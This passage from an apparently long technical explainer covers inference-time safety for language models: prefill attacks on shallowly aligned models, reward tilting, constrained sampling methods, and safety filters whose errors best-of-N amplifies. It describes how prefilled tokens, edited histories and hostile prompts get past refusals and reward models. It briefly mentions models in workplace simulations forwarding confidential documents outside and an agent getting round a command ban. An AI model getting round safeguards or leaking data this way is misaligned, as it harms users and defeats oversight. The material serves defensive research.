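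Reaching the exact tilt can be slow, though. In a 300-token answer, QAlign's random cut falls within the first five tokens only about once in 60 rounds. If only those tokens determine whether the model refuses or complies, a chain that has reached a harmful answer will spend most of its rounds rewriting the text after them.

### Training for recovery later in the answer

The right-hand column of the table shows the results of a simple remedy, in which Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples of a harmful answer that breaks off and is followed by a refusal. They put no harmful tokens before the refusal half of the time and between 1 and 100 otherwise, and mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The attack success rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3% for attacks that varied the decoding settings,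 and from 36.5% to 18.4% for automatically optimised prompts. The tests with 40 or fewer harmful tokens were well within the training range, so they don't show what would happen after several hundred.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also extends the effect, by changing how preference training is staged. Across three models, its method suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO, and 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100. These ratios measure how unlikely particular harmful texts became, so they can't be converted directly into a harmful mass.

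Substantial risk can remain even when a method greatly reduces the success of attacks with prefilled answers. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) tested Qwen-3-8B on 384 harmful prompts with prefilled answers. Its method reduced the attack success rate to 44.5%, while other methods of preserving safety had rates of 69% to 73%. The uncompromised model used for comparison had a rate of 47.4%.

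Another possibility is to use the model's internal representations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and reads the model's internal state there. Harmful and harmless answers were much easier to separate at these tokens than at the ones the model had just written, and the separation grew clearer further into the answer. So a model may continue a harmful text while internally representing it as harmful.

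*ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the concentration at the start and tries to use it. It trains the model to write an explicit decision before its reply. Experiments that overwrote this decision showed that it controlled the reply. The decision is therefore a good place to concentrate training, but the defence depends on preventing outsiders from writing it.

The evidence for shallow alignment comes from particular models, many of them small or old. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), this evidence is compatible with the idea that later training changes refusals more readily than knowledge and reasoning, but doesn't prove that this holds for every model. A developer can't tell whether a current base model resembles Llama 2 in this respect without testing it.

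Further fine-tuning can undo a change that depends on a few tokens. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless dialogue summaries, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. With a stronger penalty for changing the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the rate was 4.6% with the same penalty and 88.9% without it.

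### Who can supply the opening?

Anyone who runs an openly released model can start its answers however they like, whereas the provider decides whether users can do this with a model behind an API. Anthropic's older documentation page *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling to enforce formats and skip preambles. Claude models from version 4.6 onwards no longer support it, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog entry from the software vendor Agno. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* confirms that a prefilled request to either model returns an error, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn of the same error for Claude Haiku 5.5.

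Users can also attribute text to a model that it didn't write by editing the conversation history. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, rejects requests that include its earlier reasoning if someone has edited the messages before that reasoning. Anthropic lets users of models with this check remove the affected reasoning and continue, so edited histories are still possible.

A ban on prefilling also limits how outside developers can do reward tilting. QAlign and token-level sequential Monte Carlo need the base model to continue unfinished answers, which the ban prevents. Best-of-N needs only complete answers, so it still works.

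### When the reward can correct a shifted base

A reward for the whole answer can counteract a hostile prompt if the base model still gives some safe answers, the sampler draws them, and the reward scores them above harmful ones. If a prompt raises the probability of a harmful answer to 99.9%, the exact tilt with a reward gap of 10β would reduce it to 4.3%. Best-of-100 would still return a harmful answer 90% of the time, even with a perfect reward, because usually none of its 100 draws is safe. Limited sampling, which gives some protection when harmful answers are rare, is therefore an obstacle under this kind of prompt.

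An average attack success rate doesn't show whether the model sometimes responds safely to each instruction. With 40 harmful tokens prefilled, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful continuation 57% of the time. If that rate held for every instruction, best-of-8 with a reliable reward would return a harmful continuation 1.1% of the time. If the model instead always complied with 57% of the instructions and never with the rest, best-of-8 would make no difference. Sampling repeatedly for each instruction would distinguish these cases.

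The reward model also reads the prompt, so text that shifts the base model may mislead the reward model as well. A claim that the user has permission, for instance, could make compliance look appropriate to both. The risk is greater if a developer built both from the same pretrained model. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) shows that reward errors on unfamiliar prompts enter the exponent divided by β, and concludes that a larger β limits the damage. This helps when the base model is safe on the prompt in question. On a hostile prompt, a larger β only brings back the base distribution that the prompt has already shifted, as in this example with a harmful mass of 90%:

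| β | Harmful answers score 5 points lower | Harmful answers score 1 point higher |
|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 42% | 94% |
| 1 | 5.7% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 98.5% |

If a hostile prompt makes the reward model score harmful answers above safe ones, no value of β makes the result safer than the shifted base. One remedy is to score the answer against a short neutral restatement of the request, or without the prompt at all, so that the hostile text can't influence the score directly. But the harm in an answer sometimes depends on the question. "Yes, you can take both" is good advice about some pairs of medicines and deadly about others, so the answer alone isn't enough to score it. A developer who keeps the prompt in the reward model's input can at least score the same harmful answers after ordinary and hostile versions of a request, and check whether the hostile version narrows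 the gap between their scores and a refusal's score.

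## How can a hard safety rule be combined with a soft tilt?

A reward can make a harmful answer much rarer, but a hostile prompt can make it common again. For some harms, a developer can instead forbid the answer outright and use the reward to reweight the answers that remain.

### The constrained tilt

The combined distribution is

π(y|x) = π0(y|x) · 1[y allowed] · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z_A(x)

The indicator 1[y allowed] equals 1 if the answer passes the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Z_A(x) is the sum of the products over all allowed answers, so the probabilities again sum to one. A forbidden answer has a probability of exactly zero for any prompt, reward or β.

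Only an infinite penalty would reduce the odds of a forbidden answer to zero. A penalty of 10β, the same size as the reward gap in earlier examples, multiplies those odds by about 0.000045, and a penalty of 20β multiplies them by about two billionths.

In the barking dog example, forbidding the poisoned meat at β = 1 gives talking to the neighbour a probability of 57.6% and earplugs 42.4%. The proof for the ordinary tilt still holds when the sums include only allowed answers, so this distribution has the highest J of any that never breaks the rule. The rule lowers the best possible J only from 1.37 to 1.35, because the tilt had already made the poisoned meat rare.

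Without a reward, the result is the base distribution conditional on passing the rule. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) show in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that this distribution is closer to the base model in KL divergence than any other that always obeys the rule. Allowed answers keep their relative probabilities. If the base model is 100 times more likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America than in Africa, and the rule permits both sentences, the ratio is still 100 after conditioning.

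The rule does change absolute probabilities. If a fraction A of the base model's answers passes, the rule multiplies the probability of each allowed answer by 1/A. With a pass rate of 2%, a harmful answer that the rule doesn't cover becomes 50 times more likely, so a probability of one in 10,000 becomes one in 200. A strict rule therefore makes it more important that the base model is safe in ways the rule doesn't cover.

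### Three kinds of promise

Methods that combine safety limits with a reward make promises of different strength.

| Promise | What must be true for it to hold | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm stays below a limit | The cost score measures harm, the prompts resemble those used for calibration, and the base model can reach the limit | A few very harmful answers among many very safe ones |
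| The harm in every answer stays below a limit | The cost score is right about each answer, and the sampler returns only answers within the limit or a safe fallback | Harm that the score misses |
| No answer breaks a fixed rule | A program can check the rule exactly, and nothing changes the answer after the check | Any harm that the rule doesn't mention |

A limit on average cost is weakest when costs can be negative, because very safe answers can then offset dangerous ones. Suppose 95% of answers have a cost of −5 and the other 5%, which are dangerous, have a cost of +10. The average is −4.25, so the model satisfies a limit of −4. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". With SafeRLHF, an established training method that limits average cost, about a third of the samples in each batch were still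 unsafe near the end of training. The paper's own method prevents the offsetting by counting only the part of a cost above zero, and it left only a few unsafe samples per batch.

### Limiting average harm

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, bring the average limit to sampling without retraining. Their method, LARA, uses two learned scores, a reward r for helpfulness and a cost c for harmfulness. It aims for the highest J among distributions whose average cost is at most τ. The standard way to handle such a limit is to put a price λ on each unit of cost and subtract it from the reward:

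r_λ(x,y) = r(x,y) − λ · c(x,y)

For a fixed λ, the best distribution is the ordinary tilt with r_λ in place of r. The remaining problem is to find the right price, called the dual variable, by minimising

g(λ) = β · E_x[log E_π0 exp(r_λ(x,y)/β)] + λτ

where E_x is an average over prompts. The slope of g at λ is τ minus the average cost of the tilted model. Raising λ never increases that average cost, so a binary search finds the lowest price at which the model meets the limit. If the model meets it without any penalty, λ is zero.

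Chittepu and colleagues started from supervised versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. To calibrate λ, they drew 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset with labels for harm. They then recalculated λ on 10,000 random resamples of this data and used the 97.5th percentile, which is deliberately cautious. The resampling took about two minutes. For Llama with best-of-20, different limits gave these results:

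| Limit on average cost | Calibrated λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.0 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.0 | none | not reachable |

The trade-off worsens steeply because a tilt can only choose among answers that the base model gives. Chittepu and colleagues describe the limit of −5 as infeasible for this base model. Drawing more than 20 answers per prompt might yield less harmful ones that meet the limit, but only if the base model gives such answers often enough.

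The penalty is also finite. At λ = 0.61, an answer whose cost is 10 points higher than another's loses about 6 points of reward relative to it. At β = 1, that multiplies its odds by about 0.002, so the harmful answer becomes rarer but remains possible. The limit applies to an average over both prompts and answers, so it doesn't bound the cost for any particular prompt, and a different mix of prompts could push the average over the limit.

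Even the average guarantee is exact only for the tilted distribution over whole answers. Best-of-N approximates that distribution, and methods that apply the score token by token depart further from it, so Chittepu and colleagues call LARA a heuristic for those methods. They also prove a bound on the error from a finite calibration set, but it is far too loose to use. With rewards and costs between −5 and 5, λ at most 1, β = 1 and 20 answers per prompt, one term of the bound on the error in average cost exceeds 10¹⁷, although that error cannot be larger than 10. The evidence that calibration works comes from the experiments, where best-of-20 met every reachable limit.

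It is less clear whether the penalty made answers noticeably safer. When a separate pair of reward and cost models scored answers to 1,024 test prompts, LARA with best-of-20 had the best trade-off between reward and cost among the methods that don't change the model's weights, but SafeRLHF did better. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same answers, its ratings for best-of-20 were nearly the same with no penalty, the calibrated penalty and a much larger one. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. Its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models, so it may have been rating overall quality. That is plausible, but the results would look the same if the penalty had lowered the learned cost score without removing much harm.

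### Limiting the harm in every answer

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim for answers that stay within a cost limit "almost surely", a mathematical term for "with probability one". They give each answer a safety budget and track how much of it is left as the model writes. If z is the remaining budget, each new token updates it to

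z ← (z − cost of the token) / γ

where γ is a discount factor just below one (0.999 in their experiments). Ignoring the discount, an answer that starts with a budget of 10 and contains three sentences with costs of 3, 4 and 5 has 7, then 3, then −2 left. An answer whose budget has run out counts as infinitely bad, however helpful it is.

The guarantee holds because the average badness would be infinite if answers over the budget had any positive probability. A sampler with a finite average must give them a total probability of zero. But the theorem assumes that such a sampler exists, and none does if the base model has no answer to the prompt within the budget.

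InferenceGuard, their practical version, replaces the infinite penalty with a large number, n. The finite penalty would be a problem in an average, but not for a sampler that compares candidates one by one. With such a sampler, every safe candidate outranks every unsafe one as long as n is larger than any possible difference in helpfulness. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proves a related result for best-of-N with a penalty of λ on each unit of cost above the limit. If at least one draw is within the limit and rewards range over R points, the chosen answer exceeds the limit by at most R/λ. For a ten-point range, this bound is 0.1 with λ = 100 and about 16 with LARA's calibrated λ of 0.61.

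InferenceGuard works as follows:

1. Generate 128 continuations of 32 tokens each from the base model.
2. Score them by expected helpfulness, and give the penalty n to any that have used up their budget. In one version, a small network also predicts from the model's internal state whether the finished answer will stay within the budget.
3. If none is safe, try again, avoiding the tokens that the failed continuations used at the same positions.
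4. Keep the best quarter and repeat until the answers are complete.

After the last permitted attempt, however, the algorithm proceeds with the continuations it has, even if all of them exceed the budget, so the implementation lacks the theorem's guarantee. Ji and colleagues tested it on prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, using the supervised model Alpaca-7B and the aligned model Beaver-7B-v3. One comparison method was selection with a fixed penalty of five reward points per unit of cost.

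| Base model and method | Average cost | Answers within budget | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, one draw | 1.33 | 29.5% | 1.1 |
| Alpaca, best-of-500 with a fixed penalty | −1.27 | 52.2% | 145 |
| Alpaca, best-of-500 with the budget rule | 0.42 | 65.7% | 145 |
| Alpaca, InferenceGuard | −1.01 | 91.0% | 71 |
| Beaver, one draw | −2.89 | 75.9% | 1.2 |
| Beaver, beam search with a fixed penalty | −4.21 | 87.4% | 64 |
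| Beaver, InferenceGuard | −2.94 | 100% | 39 |

The two best-of-500 rows differ only in their selection rule. The fixed penalty gave a lower average cost, but the budget rule kept more answers within the limit. This illustrates the difference between the two promises, but not precisely, because the average-cost column probably reports a different quantity from the total that the budget limits. If they were the same quantity, 70.5% of Alpaca's single draws would have a cost above 10, and the rest would need to average below −19 to bring the overall average down to 1.33.

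The results depended heavily on the starting model. The budget rule picks an answer within the limit whenever one is available, so for about a third of the prompts, all 500 of Alpaca's answers must have been over the budget. Searching step by step found acceptable answers to most of these prompts, but only Beaver's answers all stayed within the limit. That 100% was measured by the same cost model that had guided the search. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

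### Enforcing a fixed rule

The simplest way to enforce a rule is rejection sampling, which draws answers from the base model until one passes. The accepted answers exactly follow the base model's distribution conditional on passing the rule, and the method needs no training. To add the tilt, the sampler accepts an allowed answer with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and otherwise draws again. An approximation that takes less computation is to collect N allowed answers and return the one with the highest reward.

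If the pass rate is A, it takes 1/A draws on average to get one allowed answer. At a pass rate of 2%, one allowed answer takes 50 draws, and best-of-16 among allowed answers takes about 800. On an ordinary prompt, a rule against rare harms adds almost no extra draws, because nearly every answer passes. The number of draws becomes a problem when the rule demands something unusual or when a hostile prompt makes allowed answers rare.

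Training the model to obey the rule reduces the number of draws but can't replace the check, because fine-tuning never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Kim and colleagues also prove that in some cases no fast model can reproduce the constrained distribution directly if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. For example, suppose a model writes a hard puzzle and then a guess at its solution, and the rule accepts only correct solutions. A model that reproduced the constrained distribution would write only puzzles that have a solution, so its token probabilities could be used to tell quickly whether a puzzle can be solved. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, and a rule about email addresses may be much easier to learn.

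Their method, GUARD, trains a helper model to approximate the constrained distribution and then applies rejection sampling to the helper's answers. If g is the exact constrained distribution, h the helper's distribution, h_A the distribution of its accepted answers and A_h its pass rate, then

KL(g‖h) = KL(g‖h_A) + log(1/A_h)

Bringing the helper closer to g therefore tightens the limits on both the remaining distortion and the number of draws. A poor helper slows sampling but can't lead to a violation of the rule, because every answer still has to pass the check.

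Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on two tasks. In the first, Gemma-2B had to write 30 tokens that included the string "amazing", which it did in 0.23% of draws, or once in 435. The helper passed 41.6% of the time, or about once in 2.4 draws. If training used 800,000 samples, the helper would have to produce about 1,850 accepted answers before the draws it avoided equaled the samples used to train it. In the second task, a version of GPT-2 had to write a very positive last sentence for a story with a gloomy opening, and the pass rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%.

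Prompting the model to include the word "amazing" also raised the pass rate, without any training, but it made the accepted texts less varied and moved the word towards the beginning. Neither task concerned safety. Kim and colleagues suggest using GUARD against jailbreaks but did not test this. A helper trained on ordinary prompts might well have a low pass rate on hostile ones.

### When nothing passes

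At a pass rate of 2%, the sampler needs 50 draws on average, but there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none of the first 50 passes. With 100 draws that chance is 13%, and getting it below 1% takes 228 draws. If the pass rate is zero, the sampler never stops. Sequential Monte Carlo has a similar problem, because once every unfinished answer has broken the rule, all the weights are zero and there is nothing left to resample.

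A developer therefore has to set a maximum number of draws and decide what the sampler returns when it reaches that number. Returning a refusal that the developer has checked in advance preserves the guarantee. InferenceGuard instead returns the least bad candidate in its last round, which gives up the guarantee. With Alpaca, a checked refusal would have replaced the 9% of answers that were over the budget. The maximum also stops a user from tying up the service with prompts for which almost no answer passes the rule.

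An agent can cause harm by refusing to continue. If it stops halfway through moving a database, it may leave both copies unusable. An agent's fallback should be an action that is safe from any point in the task, such as undoing the last step or handing over to a person, and the rule must always allow that action.

### Rules applied token by token

Rejecting a long answer because of its last word wastes the computation spent on the rest. Many systems instead check the rule at each step, remove the tokens that would break it, and rescale the probabilities of the remaining tokens. This method never produces a forbidden answer, but it generally doesn't sample from the constrained distribution.

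Suppose an agent has to free up space on a server. The base model begins with "delete" half the time and "archive" the other half. After "delete", it continues with "everything" 98% of the time and "old logs" 2% of the time. The rule forbids only "delete everything".

| Command | Base model | Exact constrained distribution | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Delete old logs | 1% | 2% | 50% |
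| Archive | 50% | 98% | 50% |

The token-by-token method doesn't block "delete" at the start, because an allowed continuation exists. Once the model has chosen "delete", it has to finish with words that it would rarely have used. If deleting the old logs is also harmful but the rule doesn't mention it, the token-by-token method makes this harm 50 times as likely as it is under the base model, while the exact distribution makes it twice as likely.

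Sequential Monte Carlo can correct the distortion by multiplying the weight of each unfinished answer, at each step, by the share of probability that the rule left. In the example, answers that begin with "delete" get a weight of 0.02 and those that begin with "archive" get 1, which restores the proportions of 2% and 98% when there are enough unfinished answers. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation this requires. Checking a rule against every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 is slow, so the method checks only the tokens it draws and uses a few extra checks to estimate the weights without bias. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) uses rejection sampling but avoids drawing the same rejected answers again, which raises the pass rate over time without distorting the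 distribution.

### Which harms can a rule describe?

An exact rule works when a program can decide whether an output is acceptable from the output alone, or from the output and a list. For example, a rule can limit an agent to commands on an approved list, let its database queries read but not write, cap a payment at £100, or restrict emails to company addresses. In one of the workplace simulations described earlier, models forwarded confidential documents to an outside address. A rule about recipients would have made this impossible, whatever the prompt or the reward, but it would not have stopped a model from posting the same text on a public web page it was allowed to edit.

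A list of approved commands is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because there are many ways to write the same action. An agent that can't use the usual command for deleting files might write a short program that deletes them. The rule also has to apply to the final command, after the computer has expanded any abbreviations and variables. Actions that are each within a limit can still add up to too much. Fifty payments of £100 each obey the payment rule but move £5,000, so the program should also keep a running total. The running total resembles Ji and colleagues' safety budget, except that the program can count money exactly.

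No program can check exactly whether a text is cruel, whether medical advice is dangerous for a particular patient, or whether an explanation of chemistry would help someone make a poison. These harms need a learned judge, whose score a developer can turn into a rule by setting a threshold. In one of Kim and colleagues' two tasks, the text had to contain the string "amazing", which a program can check exactly. In the other, it had to have a happy ending, which they tested by requiring a score above 0.98 from a sentiment classifier. GUARD guarantees the score as firmly as it guarantees the string, but an ending can score above 0.98 without being happy. An answer can likewise pass a learned safety check and still be unsafe, which *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) calls "safety hacking".

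## What happens when the safety filter makes mistakes?

Constrained best-of-N draws N answers, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the one with the highest reward among the rest, or nothing if none pass. The filter lets some unsafe answers through, and if the reward favours them, drawing more candidates makes the result less safe. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Akifumi Wachi, Takumi Tanabe and Youhei Akimoto work out when this safety hacking happens.

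### Contamination and amplification

Contamination, written κ, is the share of answers passing the filter that are unsafe. Amplification is the increase in that share when the final answer is selected by reward.

The contamination κ, the share of accepted answers that are harmful, depends on both the base model and the filter. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly rejects 1% of safe ones. If the base model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times, κ is about 0.01%. If a hostile prompt raises the base model's probability of a harmful answer to 90%, κ rises to 48% with the same filter.

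If the sampler picked at random among the answers that pass the filter, it would return an unsafe one with probability κ, however many answers it drew. A reward tilt multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer, κ/(1 − κ), by an amplification factor, calculated as before but only over answers that pass. With κ = 1% and a reward bonus of 5β for unsafe answers, the tilted model returns an unsafe answer 60% of the time. Under best-of-N, the amplification can keep growing with N.

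### How the number of draws matters

Constrained best-of-N returns an unsafe answer when the best unsafe candidate outscores the best safe one, so the highest scores matter more than the average ones. Choose any reward threshold t. For a single draw, let s be the probability that the answer is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let u be the same probability for an unsafe answer. Then

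P(unsafe answer returned) ≥ (1 − s)^N − (1 − s − u)^N

The right-hand side is the probability that, among the answers that pass the filter, at least one unsafe answer scores above t and no safe answer does. An unsafe answer must then win. The reverse case gives an upper bound, because an unsafe answer can't win if a safe one scores above t and no unsafe one does. Both bounds hold for every t, so one can choose the threshold that makes them tightest.

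If no safe answer scores above t, and 1% of draws are unsafe answers that pass the filter and score above t, the sampler returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time with 100 draws and at least 99% of the time with 500. When both safe and unsafe answers can score above t, the expected number of each is a good guide to which kind the sampler returns. If N draws contain on average 0.1 safe answers and three unsafe ones above t, the sampler returns an unsafe answer at least 85% of the time. If those averages are swapped, it does so at most 15% of the time.

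Wachi and colleagues also prove that the probability of selecting an unsafe answer approaches 1 as N grows, provided that t can be raised along with N so that the expected number of safe answers with rewards above t shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. This happens, for example, when the reward errors are Gaussian and have a larger standard deviation for unsafe answers, the same effect that favoured the wider group without a filter. The result holds for any κ above zero, however small.

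For a real model, the limit as N grows depends only on whether the highest-scoring answer that passes the filter is unsafe, just as it does when the tilt grows ever stronger. That answer may be so improbable that nobody will ever draw it, so the bounds for finite N are more informative than the limit at practical values of N.

An example with only two possible answers shows that best-of-N can return an unsafe answer even when the filter and reward model are accurate on average. The base model gives an unsafe answer with probability ε and a safe one otherwise. Both pass the filter, and the reward model scores the unsafe one slightly higher. Best-of-N therefore returns the unsafe answer whenever it is drawn at least once. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the limit given earlier, which is about 63% at N = 1/ε and 99% at N = 4.6/ε. If ε is one in 10,000, the filter gives the unsafe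 answer a safety score of 0.95 instead of 0, and the reward model overrates it by one point, then each model's root-mean-square error is only about 0.01. Both models would do very well in an ordinary test, but best-of-N with 10,000 draws would probably return the unsafe answer.

If a fraction ε of all draws are unsafe answers that pass the filter, the risk of returning an unsafe answer after N draws is at most Nε for any reward model. A developer who wants to keep this risk below 1% can therefore draw up to 0.01/ε answers, which is 100 answers if ε is one in 10,000.

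### A simulation with three kinds of answer

Wachi and colleagues first simulated a sampler in which 39% of draws are safe answers that pass the filter, 1% are unsafe answers that pass, and 60% are answers that the filter correctly rejects. Among answers that pass, the true reward is 0.8 for safe ones and 0.2 for unsafe ones. The learned reward is the true reward plus Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

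As N rose from 1 to 8,192, the share of unsafe selections from the draws that passed the filter rose from 2.3% to 99.96%, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. At the largest N, about 3,200 safe answers pass the filter, and the highest-scoring one typically scores about 1.5. Only about 80 unsafe answers pass, but the highest-scoring one typically scores about 2.6.

When the researchers gave the unsafe answers the same noise as the safe ones, the rate of unsafe selections fell to zero by N = 32. When the noise for unsafe answers had a standard deviation of 0.6, the rate was 70% at N = 8,192. More draws therefore increase the danger only if the reward model gives some unsafe answers high enough scores. The simulation confirms the mathematics, but its noise levels are invented, so it can't show how common such rewards are.

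### The experiment with Qwen and Llama Guard

For a more realistic test, Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from three benchmarks of harmful requests and drew 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. The filter, Meta's open safety classifier Llama Guard 3-8B, passed only answers it rated at least 95% likely to be safe. They used a different model, the HarmBench classifier, to determine which answers were actually unsafe.

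With the Beaver reward model, unsafe selections rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With Skywork, they fell to 6.8%. The researchers traced the difference by splitting the unsafe selections into those where no safe answer passed the filter and those where at least one did but an unsafe answer scored higher.

| Reason for the unsafe selection | N = 1 | N = 256, Beaver | N = 256, Skywork |
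|---|---|---|---|
| No safe answer passed | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe answer outscored every safe one | 0 | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

(Because of rounding, the parts don't add up exactly.)

With a single draw, answers don't compete, so every unsafe selection belongs in the first row. More draws reduced the number in that row because most prompts eventually produced a safe answer. The second row accounts for the whole difference between the reward models, since both ranked the same answers after the same filter decisions. Beaver gave the highest score to an unsafe answer more often than Skywork did.

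Beaver's preference is unsurprising because the project behind it trained separate models to score helpfulness and harm, and this experiment used only the helpfulness model. A developer who relies on a filter for safety might well choose a reward model that measures only helpfulness, and that choice makes amplification more likely.

The increase with Beaver is smaller than the one in the simulation. One reason is that the rate is an average over prompts, so it need not approach 100% if unsafe answers score highest on only some of them. With ShieldGemma-2B, a Google classifier, as the filter, the rate rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, with standard errors of about 1.0 and 1.3 points. These rates count only cases where at least one answer passed. The share of cases with no passing answer fell from 14.2% to 1.3%, so drawing more answers also made the system reply to more harmful requests.

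### How far to trust the measure of safety

The experiment counts an answer as safety hacking when Llama Guard accepts it and the HarmBench classifier labels it unsafe, but the HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared the classifier with human labels on 596 answers. The classifier flagged 97.4% of the harmful answers, but only 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. These figures imply it flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. At that rate, false alarms alone could account for 9.1% of selections. They probably account for much less, because Gao's test set contained many difficult cases from jailbreak attacks, while many of Qwen's safe answers were presumably plain refusals.

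The rise with N is also open to doubt. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels and found that several classifiers, including HarmBench's and Llama Guard 3, often did little better than chance on the outputs of unfamiliar models and attacks. The labels cover only answers that another classifier had already flagged as harmful, so the result exaggerates how unreliable the classifiers are on ordinary answers. The study also found that attacks which sample many answers and keep the most harmful-looking one end up keeping harmless answers that the classifier misjudges, as well as harmful ones. Beaver did not select for the HarmBench score, but it may prefer answers that sound compliant, and the HarmBench classifier may wrongly flag some of those that are harmless.

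The comparison between Beaver and Skywork is more reliable because both used the same labels. It shows that the choice of reward model changed the measured rate by a factor of two, but not how much actual harm changed.

The experiment used one generator and no more than 256 draws, and it didn't include ordinary requests, on which contamination should be much lower. The theorems and experiments assume that the sampler draws independent answers and filters them once. Sequential Monte Carlo, QAlign and agents that revise their work instead use scores to decide what to generate next. Wachi and colleagues suggest that such methods may amplify a filter's errors more, but they did not test this.

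### Limiting amplification

One remedy is to stop the reward from moving the sampler too far from the filtered base distribution, which is the base distribution conditional on passing the filter. If C is the chi-squared divergence from that distribution, Wachi and colleagues prove that

|P(unsafe) − κ| ≤ √(C · κ(1 − κ))

This is the chi-squared bound used earlier for an unfiltered model, with κ in place of p. It doesn't depend on N, and it can't guarantee a probability of an unsafe answer below κ, because a sampler with C = 0 copies the filtered base distribution and returns an unsafe answer with probability κ.

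Their method, constrained pessimistic sampling, maximises the average reward minus a penalty of β/2 times this divergence. It works as follows:

1. Draw N answers and keep those that pass the filter.
2. Clip their rewards to a fixed range, so that no extreme score can dominate.
3. Give each answer the weight max(0, (r − λ)/β), where λ is chosen to make the average weight 1.
4. Pick one answer at random, in proportion to the weights.

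The weight grows linearly with the reward, whereas an ordinary tilt's weight grows exponentially. If the clipped rewards span R points, C is at most R/β. In the simulation, R was 4, β was 1 and κ was 2.5%, so the bound on unsafe selections is 34%. A step in the proof gives a tighter limit, because no weight can exceed 1 + R/β, or 5, so unsafe selections can't exceed 5κ, or 12.5%. This works like a quantilizer's cap, with the filtered base distribution in place of the trusted one. The measured rate of unsafe selections stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N. At β = 0.02, where the cap is too loose to help, the rate reached 15% at N = 8,192.

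With Qwen and the Beaver reward, constrained pessimistic sampling stayed closer to the rate for random selection than best-of-N did. With Skywork it did worse than best-of-N, returning an unsafe answer 8.7% of the time instead of 6.8%. This can happen because the bound limits movement away from κ in both directions. Skywork tended to give its highest scores to safe answers, so choosing the top-scoring answer reduced the contamination, and constrained pessimistic sampling lost part of that benefit.

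A developer choosing between the two methods needs to know whether the reward model scores the unsafe answers that pass the filter higher than the safe ones. Checking this requires people or a better classifier to label the filter's mistakes. If good labels aren't available, the regularised method is the more cautious choice, because its limit holds even when the reward model ranks unsafe answers highest.

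### How much harm do real filters miss?

*RealGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares open safety classifiers on answers from five benchmarks. The table gives the share of harmful answers that some of the classifiers caught.

| Filter | Harmful answers caught |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 52.5% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 53.6% |
| WildGuard | 72.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, lenient setting | 74.2% |
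| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict setting | 83.0% |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 86.3% |

Even the best of these missed about one harmful answer in seven. Some of the misses may come from disagreement about what counts as harmful, since two datasets supply most of the answers and each has its own definition. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score, which combines missed harms and false alarms, of 45 out of 100 on one of those datasets but 90 on another benchmark. A stricter threshold, such as the one Wachi and colleagues used, would catch more harmful answers.

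If we take the table at face value, a learned filter protects about as well as a small soft penalty. Catching 53.6% of harmful answers reduces their probability about as much as a penalty of 0.8β, and catching 86.3% reduces it about as much as a penalty of 2β. If the base model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times and the reward always ranks harmful answers highest, best-of-100 returns a harmful answer 9.5% of the time without a filter, 4.5% with the weaker filter and 1.4% with the stronger one.

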